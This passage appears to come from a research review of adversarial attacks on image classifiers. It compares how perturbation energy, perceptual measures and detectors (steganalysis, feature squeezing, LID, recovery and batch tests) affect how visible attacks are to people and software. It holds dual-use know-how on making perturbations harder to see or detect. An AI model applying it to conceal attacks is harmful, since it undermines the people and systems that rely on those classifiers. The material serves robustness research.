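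Success rose even though the linear model predicts some loss of gain. One possible explanation is that most of the tested networks were not the one that supplied the gradient, and pushing every pixel to the limit for one network may not help against another. In *Staircase Sign Method for Boosting Adversarial Attacks* (2021), steps that kept some information about gradient size were better aligned with the target network's own gradient than plain sign steps were, with a cosine similarity 37.8% higher on average.

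An attacker doesn't need every value at the bound, even on the network that supplies the gradient. Yang and colleagues replaced PGD's sign steps with raw gradients and kept an unclipped running total, which they clipped only when computing the loss and at the end. After seven steps, 70.6% of the values were at the bound and the network's accuracy was 42.9%, compared with 86.9% and 43.2% for PGD. When they clipped the running total after every step, 59.1% of the values were at the bound, but accuracy rose to 44.5%. They did not report the norms, so the energy saving is unknown.

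### Minimum-norm attacks

Instead of fixing a bound and looking for the largest error, a minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error at all. The problem is

minimise ||δ||₂, subject to the network misclassifying x + δ.

Szegedy and colleagues approximated it in 2013 by minimising λ||δ||₂² plus a classification loss, which is the penalised objective with its sign reversed and no per-pixel bound. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 attack refined this approach. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues explain in *Smooth adversarial examples* (2020) that the attack's classification loss falls to zero once the wrong class leads by a chosen margin. Only the penalty then acts, pulling the image back towards the original until the margin is lost. The attack keeps the smallest successful perturbation and repeats the process for different values of λ.

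Later attacks avoid λ. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) describes one called DDN, which maximises the error within an L2 limit and keeps tightening that limit. The paper's own attack, FMN, extends DDN to other norms.

Zhang and colleagues compared several attacks on 1,000 photographs and two classifiers. For attacks that need a size limit, they tried several limits and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. The norms in the table are averages over successful attacks, so the rows do not share one ε.

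| Attack | Success, InceptionV3 | Mean L2 norm | Success, ResNetV2 | Mean L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sign step | 97% | 5.92 | 92% | 8.20 |
| Repeated sign steps | 100% | 5.54 | 99% | 7.58 |
| PGD with an L2 limit | 100% | 1.80 | 100% | 3.63 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 99% | 4.91 | 99% | 9.84 |
| PGD with an L2 limit, smoothed | 96% | 2.10 | 93% | 4.80 |
| Carlini and Wagner, smoothed | 99% | 3.00 | 98% | 5.99 |

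On InceptionV3, replacing the L∞ limit with an L2 limit reduced the mean norm from 5.54 to 1.80, cutting energy about ninefold. Carlini and Wagner's penalised attack produced much larger norms than the L2-limited attack, and on ResNetV2 its norm was larger than those of the sign attacks. The L2 penalty and the L2 limit are equivalent in the linear model, so this gap must come from the nonlinear losses of real networks and from how well each method searches. Zhang and colleagues suspect that part of it comes from how the Adam optimiser handles L2 penalties.

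*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compares 102 attack implementations, scoring each by how close it comes to the smallest perturbations that any of them found. DDN ranked first for the L2 norm on both image sets, and Carlini and Wagner's attack was outside the top five on both. The benchmark's limit of 2,000 passes through the network per image, forward and backward combined, handicapped Carlini and Wagner's attack, because most implementations of it run 10,000 steps for each of several values of λ.

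In the most recent work, *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combined complementary minimum-norm attacks into sets and tested them on 13 defended networks. With 4,000 passes per image, their L2 set matched or beat AutoAttack, the standard test suite, on 12 of the 13 networks. AutoAttack used up to 7,566 passes. They use these attacks to measure how robust a network is, not to conceal perturbations. The norm an attack finds is only an upper limit on the true minimum, since a better search might find a smaller perturbation.

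Minimum-norm attacks lower energy more directly than a penalty under a fixed ε, but they can change a few pixels by far more than ε. They also stop as soon as the label changes, so an attacker who wants a large or lasting error may need more energy than the minimum.

### Masks, weighting and smoothness

A mask leaves unimportant pixels unchanged and lets the rest change by the full ε. In the four-value example, changing only the two most important values gives a gain of 6 at an energy of 2. The penalty gives 6.29 at the same energy, so the mask is nearly as good. The mask lowers energy as long as the attacker doesn't offset the reduction with larger changes elsewhere.

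*Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) allows larger changes in some parts of the image. It fixes the average absolute change at 4/255 but lets individual pixel values change by about 12/255. A map of the values' importance to the network guides where the changes go, and it improved results on all three of the paper's datasets. Changing every value by 4/255 and changing a third of them by 12/255 give the same total absolute change, but the second has three times the energy. A mask used with a fixed average change can therefore raise the energy while leaving most of the image almost untouched.

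When the total change is fixed instead, capping the change to each pixel can lower the energy, because spreading the same total more evenly always lowers it. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) added per-pixel caps to attacks that limit the total absolute change. With that total closely matched, the capped perturbations had lower peaks and covered more of the image.

Another way to reshape a perturbation is to multiply it by a map of local variation, which makes it weaker in flat areas of the picture and relatively stronger in textured ones. Karli, Sen and Temizel (2022) tried this in *Improving Perceptual Quality of Adversarial Images*. At a fixed attack strength, the reshaped perturbation fooled the network less often, so they raised the strength until the fooling rate matched that of the original attack. They also tested L2-minimisation, which moves a finished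 adversarial image back towards the original image for up to ten steps, stopping before the network recovers the right label. The table gives their results for 1,000 photographs and the classifier ResNet50.

| Version | One sign step, 60% fooled: L2 | LPIPS × 100 | Repeated sign steps, 90% fooled: L2 | LPIPS × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| L2-minimisation | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
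| Variance weighting | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

For the one-step attack, L2-minimisation cut the energy by about 60%, judging by the average norms, and variance weighting raised it by about 27%. Both roughly halved the LPIPS distance. The two kinds of perturbation fooled the network equally often and had almost the same LPIPS score, although the variance-weighted ones had three times the energy. The effects were much smaller on the tiny images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, where L2-minimisation reduced the norm from 1.14 to 1.09 at the same 60% fooling rate. L2-minimisation did not improve Carlini and Wagner's attack, which already minimises the L2 norm. Karli and colleagues also tried minimising LPIPS itself, which lowered that score further but reduced the energy less on the photographs.

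A smoothness penalty penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, for example through the sum of (δᵢ − δⱼ)² over neighbouring pairs. Adding ε to every pixel makes this penalty zero but gives the perturbation the maximum energy allowed by the per-pixel limit. On its own, smoothness therefore only changes the shape of a perturbation, and its effect on energy depends on the rest of the attack.

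Zhang and colleagues tested two ways of making perturbations that are smooth where the photograph is smooth but can change sharply across its edges. When they built the smoothing into Carlini and Wagner's attack, which also penalises the L2 norm, the mean norm on InceptionV3 fell from 4.91 to 3.00 at the same success rate, a 63% cut in energy. When they instead smoothed the gradient at each step of PGD with an L2 limit, the norm rose from 1.80 to 2.10. On handwritten digits it almost doubled, from 1.71 to 3.36. They explain that on some images the smoothed step is only weakly correlated with the gradient, so the attack needs a larger change to succeed.

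### Where the linear model fails

The derivation assumes that the gradient stays the same as the image changes. If it did, one step would work as well as many. In AttackBench, however, the one-step sign attack scored 62.9% under the L∞ norm on CIFAR-10, while the best repeated attack scored 97.6%. Attackers therefore recompute the gradient after every small step. With a penalty, each step follows g − 2λδ instead of g, so a pixel value keeps moving outwards only while its current gradient exceeds 2λ times the change already made. This process may not find the best perturbation, and the trade-off between gain and energy may not match the simple example.

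The right λ also depends on the scale of the gradient. If one image's gradients are 100 times smaller than another's, the same λ can almost erase the first image's perturbation while leaving the second's at the bound. Dai and colleagues made λ proportional to the number of pixel values so that one setting would work across image sizes, but they still chose λ separately for each base attack. In their tests of the L∞ penalty, a moderate range worked well, while larger values sharply reduced both the success rate and the size of the perturbation.

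If the original pixel values are whole numbers, rounding to 8 bits removes any change smaller than half a grey level. With Gaussian gradients and 2λε = s, this has little effect at ε = 8/255, where it removes about 5% of the changes. At ε = 1/255, it removes 38% of them and turns the rest into full steps of one grey level, so the penalty only determines which pixels change. The rounded perturbation has 62% of the sign attack's energy and 88% of its gain.

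Like the perturbations in the Pong tests, some others may be too small for an 8-bit file to store. If Karli and colleagues measured norms on a 0 to 1 scale over the full 299×299 images, the one-step attack, with a norm of 0.55, changed every pixel value by about a quarter of a grey level.

Finally, a penalty can make a perturbation easier to detect even as it lowers the energy. In the linear model, no pixel changes more under the penalty than under the sign attack, so d′ for a known pattern cannot rise if the noise is Gaussian and independent in each pixel. If the noise is correlated between pixels, d′ can rise because the penalty changes the pattern's shape. Suppose the earlier pair of values has g = (2, 1) and ε = 1, and the noise has standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.9. The sign attack changes the values by (1, 1), and d′ is 1.03. With 2λ = 2, the penalised attack changes them by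 (1, 0.5), which lowers the energy by 37.5% but raises d′ to 1.36.

Image-quality scores can conflict in the same way. In Dai and colleagues' comparison, the L2 penalty improved PSNR and LPIPS but worsened FID from 59.9 to 68.6. FID measures how far the statistics of a whole set of altered images have moved from those of the originals. Dai and colleagues used no human judges, and they suggest human studies as the natural next step.

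## Does the L2 norm predict what people notice in a still image?

The L2 norm gives equal changes in pixel values the same weight, but how visible a change is to people depends on its colour, how fine its pattern is and what surrounds it. The norm is therefore a reasonable guide to visibility when an attacker makes one kind of perturbation stronger or weaker, but a poor one for comparing different kinds.

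### How visibility depends on the pattern

Psychologists measure contrast sensitivity by showing people striped patterns and reducing the contrast between the light and dark stripes until they disappear. People can see the faintest contrast when there are roughly two to five pairs of stripes per degree of visual angle. A degree is about the width of a little finger held at arm's length. Coarser patterns, such as a gradual change in brightness across a picture, need more contrast to be visible, and finer ones need much more. Beyond about 50 or 60 pairs per degree, the stripes blend into grey at any contrast.

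Screen size and viewing distance therefore affect what people notice but don't change the L2 norm. Suppose an image 224 pixels wide covers 8 degrees of a viewer's visual field. One-pixel stripes then form 14 pairs of stripes per degree, well above the range that people see best. If the viewer enlarges the image to 32 degrees, the same stripes form 3.5 pairs per degree, which is inside that range. Many adversarial perturbations vary from one pixel to the next, so someone who zooms in may see speckle that was invisible at the original size. Software doesn't have this difficulty with fine patterns, and in smoothly varying noise it can detect them more easily than coarse ones.

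Texture also hides changes, an effect psychologists call masking. Faint speckle is harder to see on gravel or leaves than on a clear sky, because the eye is already responding strongly to the texture. Masking is strongest when the texture and the change have a similar scale and orientation.

Image engineers have long known that images with equal error can look very different. They usually measure error by the mean squared error (MSE), which is the energy divided by the number of pixel values, so altered copies of one picture with the same MSE are also the same L2 distance from the original. *Mean Squared Error: Love It or Leave It?* (Wang and Bovik, 2009) shows several altered copies of a photograph of Einstein with nearly the same MSE. Those with a shift in brightness or a stretch in contrast still look like good photographs, while noise, blur and heavy compression visibly spoil the others.

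Two changes with the same L2 norm can differ greatly in how noticeable they are. In a 224×224 colour image, brightening every value by 4 grey levels takes exactly the same energy as changing every value in one 16×16 square by 56 levels. Most people would probably miss the first change if they had no original to compare, but the square is hard to miss on a plain background. Borji adds that a change with a small norm can also greatly alter a picture's appearance, for example when someone removes a few important edges.

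### Making one kind of perturbation stronger or weaker

The faintest perturbations tested on people in these studies come from work on the brain. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) designed perturbations to alter the responses of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex, and checked whether people could see them. They recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and collected about 138,000 trials. In each trial, two images appeared for a tenth of a second each, separated by a grey screen for another tenth. The participant then said whether the images were identical. Half the pairs contained a clean image and its perturbed version, and half showed the same image twice.

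At ε = 1, participants were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They said "different" only about 2 percentage points more often for altered pairs than for identical ones. They were paying attention, since they scored 97.4% on pairs of obviously different photographs.

In this study, ε limits the L2 norm, whereas elsewhere it usually limits the largest change to a pixel value. Guo and colleagues note that turning one pixel from black to white gives a norm of 1.73, or √3, so the pixel values must run from 0 to 1 in three colour channels. They also convert another study's L∞ bound of 32/255 to an L2 norm of 48.7, which matches a 224×224 colour image. For an image of that size, a norm of 1 is an RMS change of about two-thirds of a grey level. The monkey's neurons still responded to perturbations this small. Guo and colleagues describe the norms used in an earlier experiment,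 between 21.4 and 43, as clearly visible. These are RMS changes of about 14 to 28 grey levels.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, covered the range between these extremes. They tested seven attacks at three strengths each and collected about 14,000 judgements of 2,800 image pairs on Mechanical Turk. Participants saw a clean photograph and its perturbed version in random order, for one second each, with a quarter-second blank screen in between, and then said whether the images were the same or different. When the two images were identical, 4.1% of answers were "different".

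The table shows two of the seven attacks, with the L2 limits converted to the 0 to 1 scale and images assumed to be the usual 224×224×3 size. For the L∞ attack, it lists the largest L2 norm the bound allows.

| Strength | L∞ bound | Largest L2 norm | Judged different | L2 limit | Judged different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2/255 | 3.0 | 7% | 2.4 | 8% |
| Medium | 4/255 | 6.1 | 11% | 4.7 | 12% |
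| Large | 8/255 | 12.2 | 39% | 9.4 | 51% |

Within each attack, a smaller perturbation was harder to notice at every step, but the benefit was uneven. Halving the largest L2 perturbation cut the share of people who noticed it from 51% to 12%. Halving it again cut the share only to 8%, not far above the 4.1% for identical images.

Treating the 4.1% as a false-positive rate gives a rough sensitivity index (d′) for each of these percentages. For the L2 attack, d′ is about 0.3, 0.6 and 1.8 at the three strengths. The first doubling of the norm multiplied d′ by 1.7 and the second by 3.1. Each doubling would multiply d′ by 2 for a detector given the pattern and by 4 for an energy detector, so people fell roughly between the two. The comparison is loose because tasks with two images require a more complicated formula for d′, and the small percentages are uncertain.

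Both of these experiments showed people the clean image, but in the most recent human test, participants judged single images. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, recruited 330 people through the online platform Prolific. They showed each participant 50 photographs of birds at 224×224 pixels and asked whether each photograph had been perturbed. The L∞ bounds were 1, 2, 4 and 8 out of 255, so the largest possible energy rose by a factor of 64 from the weakest setting to the strongest.

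Participants almost always missed the weakest perturbations. They detected more than half at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that weak perturbations are more dangerous wherever a human operator could spot an anomaly, because an operator can usually identify the cause of a failure at 8/255.

Participants rarely flagged images perturbed at 1/255, so calling every image perturbed can't explain the result. That strategy would have scored 100% on the perturbed images, which made up four-fifths of this survey. Calculating d′ also requires the false-alarm rate on clean images, which the study plots but doesn't state as a number. The survey differed from real inspection because participants had seen a labelled perturbation at 8/255 before they started and could compare a picture with their memory of another version. Each set of 50 images consisted of 10 photographs in five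 versions, one of them clean.

With the same bound of 8/255, people detected over 80% of altered images in this survey but 39% in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment, even though only that experiment showed the clean image right before or after the altered one. Several differences could explain this. Redgrave and Czajka told people what kind of change to look for, while Laidlaw and colleagues gave them one second per image. The blank screen between the clean and altered images also makes changes harder to spot, because it removes the flicker that would draw the eye. Laidlaw and colleagues also computed their perturbations against networks trained to resist the same attack, which may make the perturbations look different. We therefore can't compare detection rates across experiments to conclude that one ε is visible and another is not, although both experiments agree on the direction of the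 effect.

Some user studies measure how well people perform a task rather than whether they notice the perturbation. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation*, Shah, Jain and colleagues (2019) attacked networks that locate a person's joints in a photograph, and reported that the perturbations did not interfere with human performance. This doesn't establish that the perturbations were hard to notice, because a person can see speckle all over a picture and still point to the elbow correctly.

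### Different patterns at the point where people notice them

Sen and colleagues let each participant adjust the strength of the perturbation until the change was just noticeable, rather than choosing a strength and counting how many people noticed it. If people judged images by L2 norm, all patterns on a given photograph would become noticeable at about the same norm.

They enrolled 68 Mechanical Turk workers and kept the 42 who passed four attention checks. Each worker judged 10 patterns on each of three 299×299-pixel photographs: a panda, a macaw and a cat. Two of the patterns came from real attacks, the one-step sign attack and PGD. The other eight were artificial. They changed a chosen set of values by equal amounts, raising dark values and lowering bright ones. The table gives the median thresholds for five patterns on the panda and the norms calculated from those thresholds, on the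 0 to 1 scale.

| Pattern on the panda | Change per altered value, in grey levels | L2 norm when just noticeable |
|---|---|---|
| 96 scattered pixels, all colours | 31 | 2.1 |
| 288 scattered pixels, red only | 57.5 | 3.8 |
| One 101×101 square | 6 | 4.1 |
| One-step sign attack | about 4 | about 8.1 |
| Whole image | 9.5 | 19.3 |

People did not notice the whole-image pattern until its norm was more than nine times that of the scattered pixels, or about 87 times the energy. On the macaw, the whole-image change needed a norm of 17.3, compared with 4.1 for the PGD perturbation, so it needed about 18 times the energy.

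Surprisingly, the table also shows that people needed a larger change per value to notice a pattern over the whole panda image than one over only a square in the middle, even though the whole-image pattern covers the square too. A change to the whole image has no visible edge, and Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the panda's black and white fur.

These results rule out the L2 norm as an exact measure, but some other norm might still work. A p-norm raises the size of each change to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. The L2 norm is the case p = 2. If an attacker changes s values by the same amount a, the p-norm is

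a·s^(1/p),

which depends only on a and s. Whatever p is, two patterns that change the same number of values should therefore become noticeable at the same a. On the cat, people noticed changes to 288 red values around the eyes at a median of 37 grey levels, but needed 62 levels when the 288 values were scattered at random. The difference was far too large to be chance. No p-norm can account for it, since none of them depends on where the changes are.

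The closest approximation was p = 3, which gives large changes more weight than the L2 norm does. For the five patterns in the table, the 3-norms at the threshold differ by a factor of about 3.3, compared with 9.4 for the L2 norm. Sen and colleagues still found a lot of variation with p = 3. The structural similarity index also failed their tests, and so did the earth mover's distance, which compares the overall distributions of pixel values in two images.

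For attacks that follow the network's gradient, the L2 norm is probably less misleading than this experiment suggests. Such attacks would not normally produce a neat square, or brighten every dark value and darken every bright one by the same amount. The experiment also used only three photographs, so the thresholds may reflect features of those pictures, such as the panda's fur. Still, it shows that the L2 norm at which people notice a change can vary widely, even in one picture and with the original available.

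An earlier study by Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tested whether people still recognise what an altered picture shows. According to Sen and colleagues, it found that people could put two altered images into different categories even when both were equally far from the original by the norm being tested. They measured distance by the number of changed values, the L2 norm and the L∞ norm, using handwritten digits and very small photographs. A change usually becomes noticeable well before it makes the content unrecognisable, so this result concerns much stronger perturbations than most attackers would use.

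### Colour, warping and texture

Attackers can also use colour to make large changes hard to notice. On a standard screen, green contributes about 72% of the brightness of white, red about 21% and blue about 7%. A small change to a grey pixel's green value therefore alters its brightness about ten times as much as an equal change to its blue value, even though both changes have the same L2 norm.

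Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) used this difference in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*. They penalised the colour difference given by CIEDE2000, a formula that colour scientists fitted to human judgements, instead of the L2 norm of the red, green and blue changes. They reported perturbations that were larger in ordinary pixel values but less visible.

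Other attacks recolour an image or transfer a texture to it, without any limit on the norm. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) tested both with 598 Mechanical Turk workers. They saw an altered image and its original together for three seconds, then chose the one that looked more realistic. At least 10 workers judged each pair. They chose the recoloured image 47.6% of the time and the textured one 43.3% of the time.

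Those figures are close to guessing, and correspond to a d′ of about 0.1 and 0.2. But workers were asked which image looked real. A worker might see at once that a car is blue in one picture and green in the other, and still not know which colour is original. The result shows that large changes can look natural to someone without prior knowledge of the scene, but leaves open whether people can see the difference between the two images.

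When Laidlaw and colleagues asked people whether two images differed, people noticed recolouring more often than slight warping. They noticed the recolouring attack in 14%, 42% and 75% of pairs at its three strengths, and the warping attack in 8%, 17% and 37%. Warping moves edges by a small distance, which can change nearby pixel values a lot, so its L2 distance can be large even when the picture looks almost the same.

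Attackers can also place changes where texture masks them. Karli and colleagues did this with variance weighting, which improved the LPIPS score even though it raised the energy. But LPIPS is a computed score, so the value of that result depends on how well LPIPS matches human perception.

### Do similarity scores predict visibility better?

Laidlaw and colleagues computed LPIPS, the distance based on a neural network's features, for every pair in their experiment. They compared the average LPIPS of each group of pairs with the share of people who saw a difference. The correlation was 0.94 with features from the image classifier AlexNet. The L2 distance correlated less well than that, and less well even than LPIPS with an untrained network.

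A correlation between group averages shows that LPIPS ranks attacks and strengths well, but not that it can predict whether a particular viewer will notice a change in a particular photograph. The experiment used one set of photographs and a short viewing time, and its five conventional attack types were already known to researchers.

LPIPS also depends on an L2 norm, but one taken over features. If φ(x) is the list of normalised features for an image x, the version in this study is

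LPIPS = ||φ(x + δ) − φ(x)||₂.

For a small perturbation δ, the LPIPS distance is approximately ||Jδ||₂, where J is the matrix of how strongly each feature responds to each pixel value. Halving a small perturbation therefore roughly halves its LPIPS distance, just as it halves its L2 norm. But two perturbations with different patterns can have the same L2 norm and different LPIPS distances, because J gives more weight to some patterns than to others. LPIPS predicts visibility well if those weights are similar to the sensitivities of human vision.

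The high correlation seems to conflict with the findings of Sen and colleagues, whose test of network features failed badly. On the macaw, the feature distance at the point where people noticed the change was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for the PGD perturbation. This is probably because Sen and colleagues took the features from the last hidden layer of Inception V3, the network they had attacked to make the PGD pattern. The attack was designed to disrupt that network's output, so it moved those features a long way while barely changing the picture. In the other experiment, AlexNet was not the target, and LPIPS combines features from several layers, including early ones that respond to simple edges and colours.

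An attacker can also target the similarity score. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) starts with a reference image and two altered versions, where the scores match people's judgement of which version is closer to the reference. It then adds a perturbation that people do not notice, which often reverses the scores' ranking without changing people's judgement. A low LPIPS distance is therefore weaker evidence of concealment if the attacker optimised the image to achieve it.

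Laidlaw and colleagues tested two attacks, PPGD and LPA, that limit the LPIPS distance directly. At the same LPIPS limit of 0.5, people noticed PPGD's changes in 9% of pairs and LPA's in 27%, so the limit alone doesn't determine how visible an attack is. PPGD's changes may have stayed further below the limit, or LPA may have made changes that are more visible than their LPIPS distance suggests.

LPIPS is one of many possible replacements for the L2 norm. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues start from the position that norms do not correlate with human judgement. They built a public database of adversarial images with human ratings of how faithful each one is to its original, and used it to evaluate 15 image-quality measures as alternatives.

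*Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) is a larger comparison, covering 20 attacks, six image datasets and 24 measures. Half of the attacks perturb the input to an ordinary network. The other half are backdoor attacks, in which a network has learned to react to a hidden trigger such as a small square. People gave more than 30,000 judgements in over 1,500 questionnaire responses. For some questions, they said whether they could see the difference between the original and the altered image. For others, they tried to identify altered images without seeing the original.

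The measures often disagreed with one another, as four of the ordinary attacks show. MSE here uses pixel values from 0 to 255.

| Attack | MSE | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sign step | 59.2 | 30.4 dB | 0.928 | 0.011 |
| PGD | 35.1 | 32.8 dB | 0.957 | 0.005 |
| SmoothFool | 65.3 | 34.4 dB | 0.963 | 0.003 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 3.7 | 44.3 dB | 0.996 | 0.0002 |

SmoothFool, which makes perturbations vary gradually across the image, had the highest average energy but better SSIM and LPIPS scores than PGD. Averaging explains part of this mismatch. SmoothFool's average PSNR was also better than PGD's, so a few heavily altered images probably account for much of its energy. Carlini and Wagner's attack was best on all four measures, so the four measures give the same ranking when the difference in energy is large enough.

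Liu and colleagues conclude from the human responses that most of the attacks are visible, although attack papers commonly claim otherwise. They found that some image-quality measures are useful guides for attackers, but that a significant gap remains between any measured quality and what people notice.

### How the two sets of results fit together

A simple model of vision can account for both. Split a perturbation into components, each with one scale, colour and position in the picture, so that the squares of their sizes a₁, a₂, … add up to the energy. Let s₁, s₂, … be the viewer's sensitivity to each component, which takes in the viewing distance and any masking by texture. If the visible parts combine in the same way as the signal in a matched filter, the visibility of the perturbation is

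V = √(s₁²a₁² + s₂²a₂² + …), so that s_min·||δ||₂ ≤ V ≤ s_max·||δ||₂,

where s_min and s_max are the lowest and highest sensitivities. Halving the perturbation halves every component and therefore halves V. That matches the falling detection rates within a single attack. If the pattern changes, some of its energy can move from components that people hardly see to ones that they see easily, and V can rise while the energy falls.

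In this model, every pattern should have the same V when a viewer can only just notice it, so the thresholds for the panda imply that sensitivity varied by a factor of at least 9.4. To guarantee that an arbitrary new pattern is less visible than an old one, an attacker would have to give it less than about 1/87 of the old pattern's energy. The model is approximate. It leaves out effects such as viewers' attention to an animal's eyes, and the better fit of the 3-norm suggests that strong local changes affect visibility more than their squares would indicate.

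Lowering the energy of a gradient-based attack doesn't usually change the pattern so drastically. The closest human evidence comes from the L∞ and L2 attacks in the experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues. At each strength, the L2 attack's maximum norm was about 23% below the L∞ attack's, so its maximum energy was about 40% lower. People still noticed the L2 attack slightly more often, in 51% of pairs compared with 39% at the highest strength. The L2 attack had the lower energy only if the L∞ attack used more than 60% of the energy available to it, which is plausible for PGD, though attacks don't always use that much.

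Even so, the L2 attack succeeded more often than the L∞ attack at similar visibility. At medium strength, people noticed the L2 attack in 12% of pairs and it succeeded on 59.0% of images, compared with 11% and 44.3% for the L∞ attack. Laidlaw and colleagues found that L2 attacks were the strongest relative to their visibility among the five conventional types. An L2 limit lets the attacker put large changes where they affect the network most, so it can be useful for building an attack even though it measures visibility poorly. PPGD did better still, with 9% noticed and 68.6% success. However, each attack was tested on a network trained to resist that same attack, so these success rates partly reflect how well each network's training worked.

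Penalizing energy may therefore make an attack less visible to people, but small reductions in energy don't reliably do so. The L2 penalty in Dai and colleagues' comparison reduced energy by about 28%, which lowers the norm by only 15%. A modest shift of the perturbation from foliage to sky could cancel that. Reducing the norm to a quarter within the same type of attack is much more reliable. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment, this lowered the share of people who noticed from 51% to 8%. At an RMS change of less than one grey level, people who see each image only briefly are already close to guessing, so lowering the energy further makes the attack almost no harder for them to notice.

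## Do automated detectors miss lower-energy perturbations in still images?

An automated detector may catch a perturbation that is too faint for people to notice. Whether lower energy helps the attacker depends on what the detector measures. Some detectors look for differences from clean images, and those differences usually shrink with the perturbation. Others test whether the classifier's output is unstable, and the output can be especially unstable when the perturbation is barely strong enough to fool the classifier.

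### What the detectors measure

Steganalysis methods, which look for messages hidden in image files, can also detect adversarial perturbations. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, and added noise disturbs that regularity. *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (2018) uses a set of measurements called SPAM, which takes the differences between neighbouring pixels in eight directions and records how often one difference follows another. The fuller version considers runs of three differences, each between −3 and 3. There are 7³ = 343 possible runs, and SPAM keeps two sets of them, giving 686 numbers per image. The spatial rich model extends the same idea with more ways of extracting residuals.

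A weaker version of the same speckle should disturb fewer of these differences, so detection should rise with energy, but it also depends on the pattern. Brightening every pixel by 4 grey levels leaves all the differences unchanged, unless some values are capped at the top of the scale. Randomly raising or lowering each pixel by one level uses a sixteenth of the energy but changes many of the differences.

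Another kind of detector simplifies the image slightly and checks whether the classifier's output changes. *Feature Squeezing* reduces the number of possible pixel values or replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. If p is the classifier's list of class probabilities for the original image and q is the list for the squeezed one, the score is

|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …,

which runs from 0 to 2. The detector takes the largest score from several squeezers and raises an alarm if it passes a threshold. Compression can serve the same purpose. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested JPEG compression and other transformations as a way to restore the right label, and their best defence, which used a different transformation, stopped 60% of strong attacks by an attacker who knew the network but not the defence.

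Detectors can also compare the network's internal features for an image with those for clean images. Deep k-nearest neighbours (DkNN) looks up the most similar stored examples, and local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how the neighbourhood around the image expands. As with LPIPS, halving a small perturbation roughly halves how far it moves the features. But a lower-energy perturbation with a different shape can move them further, because an attack changes the output by changing the features.

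### Detection rates at different strengths

*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed recent figures. Its detector combines two scores. The first, recovery testing, uses small networks trained on clean images to reconstruct the features of earlier layers from those of the last layer. The score rises when the reconstruction fails, especially if the failure is concentrated in a few layers. The second, logit-layer testing, applies mild transformations to the image and measures how much the output changes relative to the internal features.

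The table gives results for small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset at ε = 8/255. The attacker ignored the detector. AutoAttack is the standard test suite. The last column shows the share of images that fooled the classifier without setting off the detector.

| Attack | Detected at 5% false positives | Detected at 10% false positives | Fooled both, at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign step | 84.8% | 94.1% | 9.2% |
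| PGD | 99.3% | 99.7% | 0.7% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 90.5% | 96.5% | 3.9% |
| AutoAttack | 88.9% | 89.9% | 11.1% |

The one-step attack uses nearly all the energy the bound allows, yet the detector caught it least often at a 5% false-positive rate. A higher-energy attack is therefore not always easier for this detector to find than a different, lower-energy one.

Yun and colleagues also varied ε from 0.01 to 0.1, which raises the largest possible energy a hundredfold. They scored detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random perturbed image gets a higher score than a random clean one, so 50% is guessing. At smaller ε, and so lower energy, recovery testing (the reconstruction test) and the combined detector generally did worse, while logit-layer testing (the instability test) often did better on the same images and the same network.

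Yun and colleagues compared their method with older feature-based detectors on the larger photographs of ImageNet. The one-step attack used ε = 0.05 and PGD used ε = 0.02. Carlini and Wagner's minimum-norm attack probably used the least energy, although Yun and colleagues don't report its norm.

| Detector | One sign step, AUC | PGD, AUC | Carlini and Wagner, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DkNN | 89.2% | 78.0% | 68.9% |
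| LID, trained on the same attack | 99.2% | 98.1% | 58.8% |
| Recovery testing | 94.3% | 99.99% | 92.2% |

All three detectors did worst on Carlini and Wagner's attack, as one would expect if smaller perturbations move the features less. DkNN on CIFAR-10 was an exception, with an AUC of 62% for both the one-step attack and Carlini and Wagner's, and 51% for PGD. LID also depended heavily on its training, and its AUC for PGD on ImageNet fell from 98.1% to 52.6% when it had not been trained on PGD examples.

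A detector can combine weak evidence from many images by testing them together. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming images with a clean reference set, using a threshold set so that at most 5% of clean batches cause an alarm. It measures the spread of the network's features across the batch and how much each image's features vary when Gaussian noise is added. With batches of 50 perturbed images, the two measurements combined caught essentially every batch for all five attacks once ε reached 4/255, while each measurement alone did so only at 6/255. Lower-energy perturbations are harder for this detector to catch too, although the defender can compensate by collecting more images.

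For PGD at 4/255, the combined test caught every batch of 10 images. An older test, which looks for a shift in the average features, caught 29% of batches of 10 and 83% of batches of 50. These batches contained only perturbed images. When 80% of the images in a batch of 50 were clean, the combined test's detection rate fell to 35%, so an attacker who perturbs only occasional images is much harder to catch this way.

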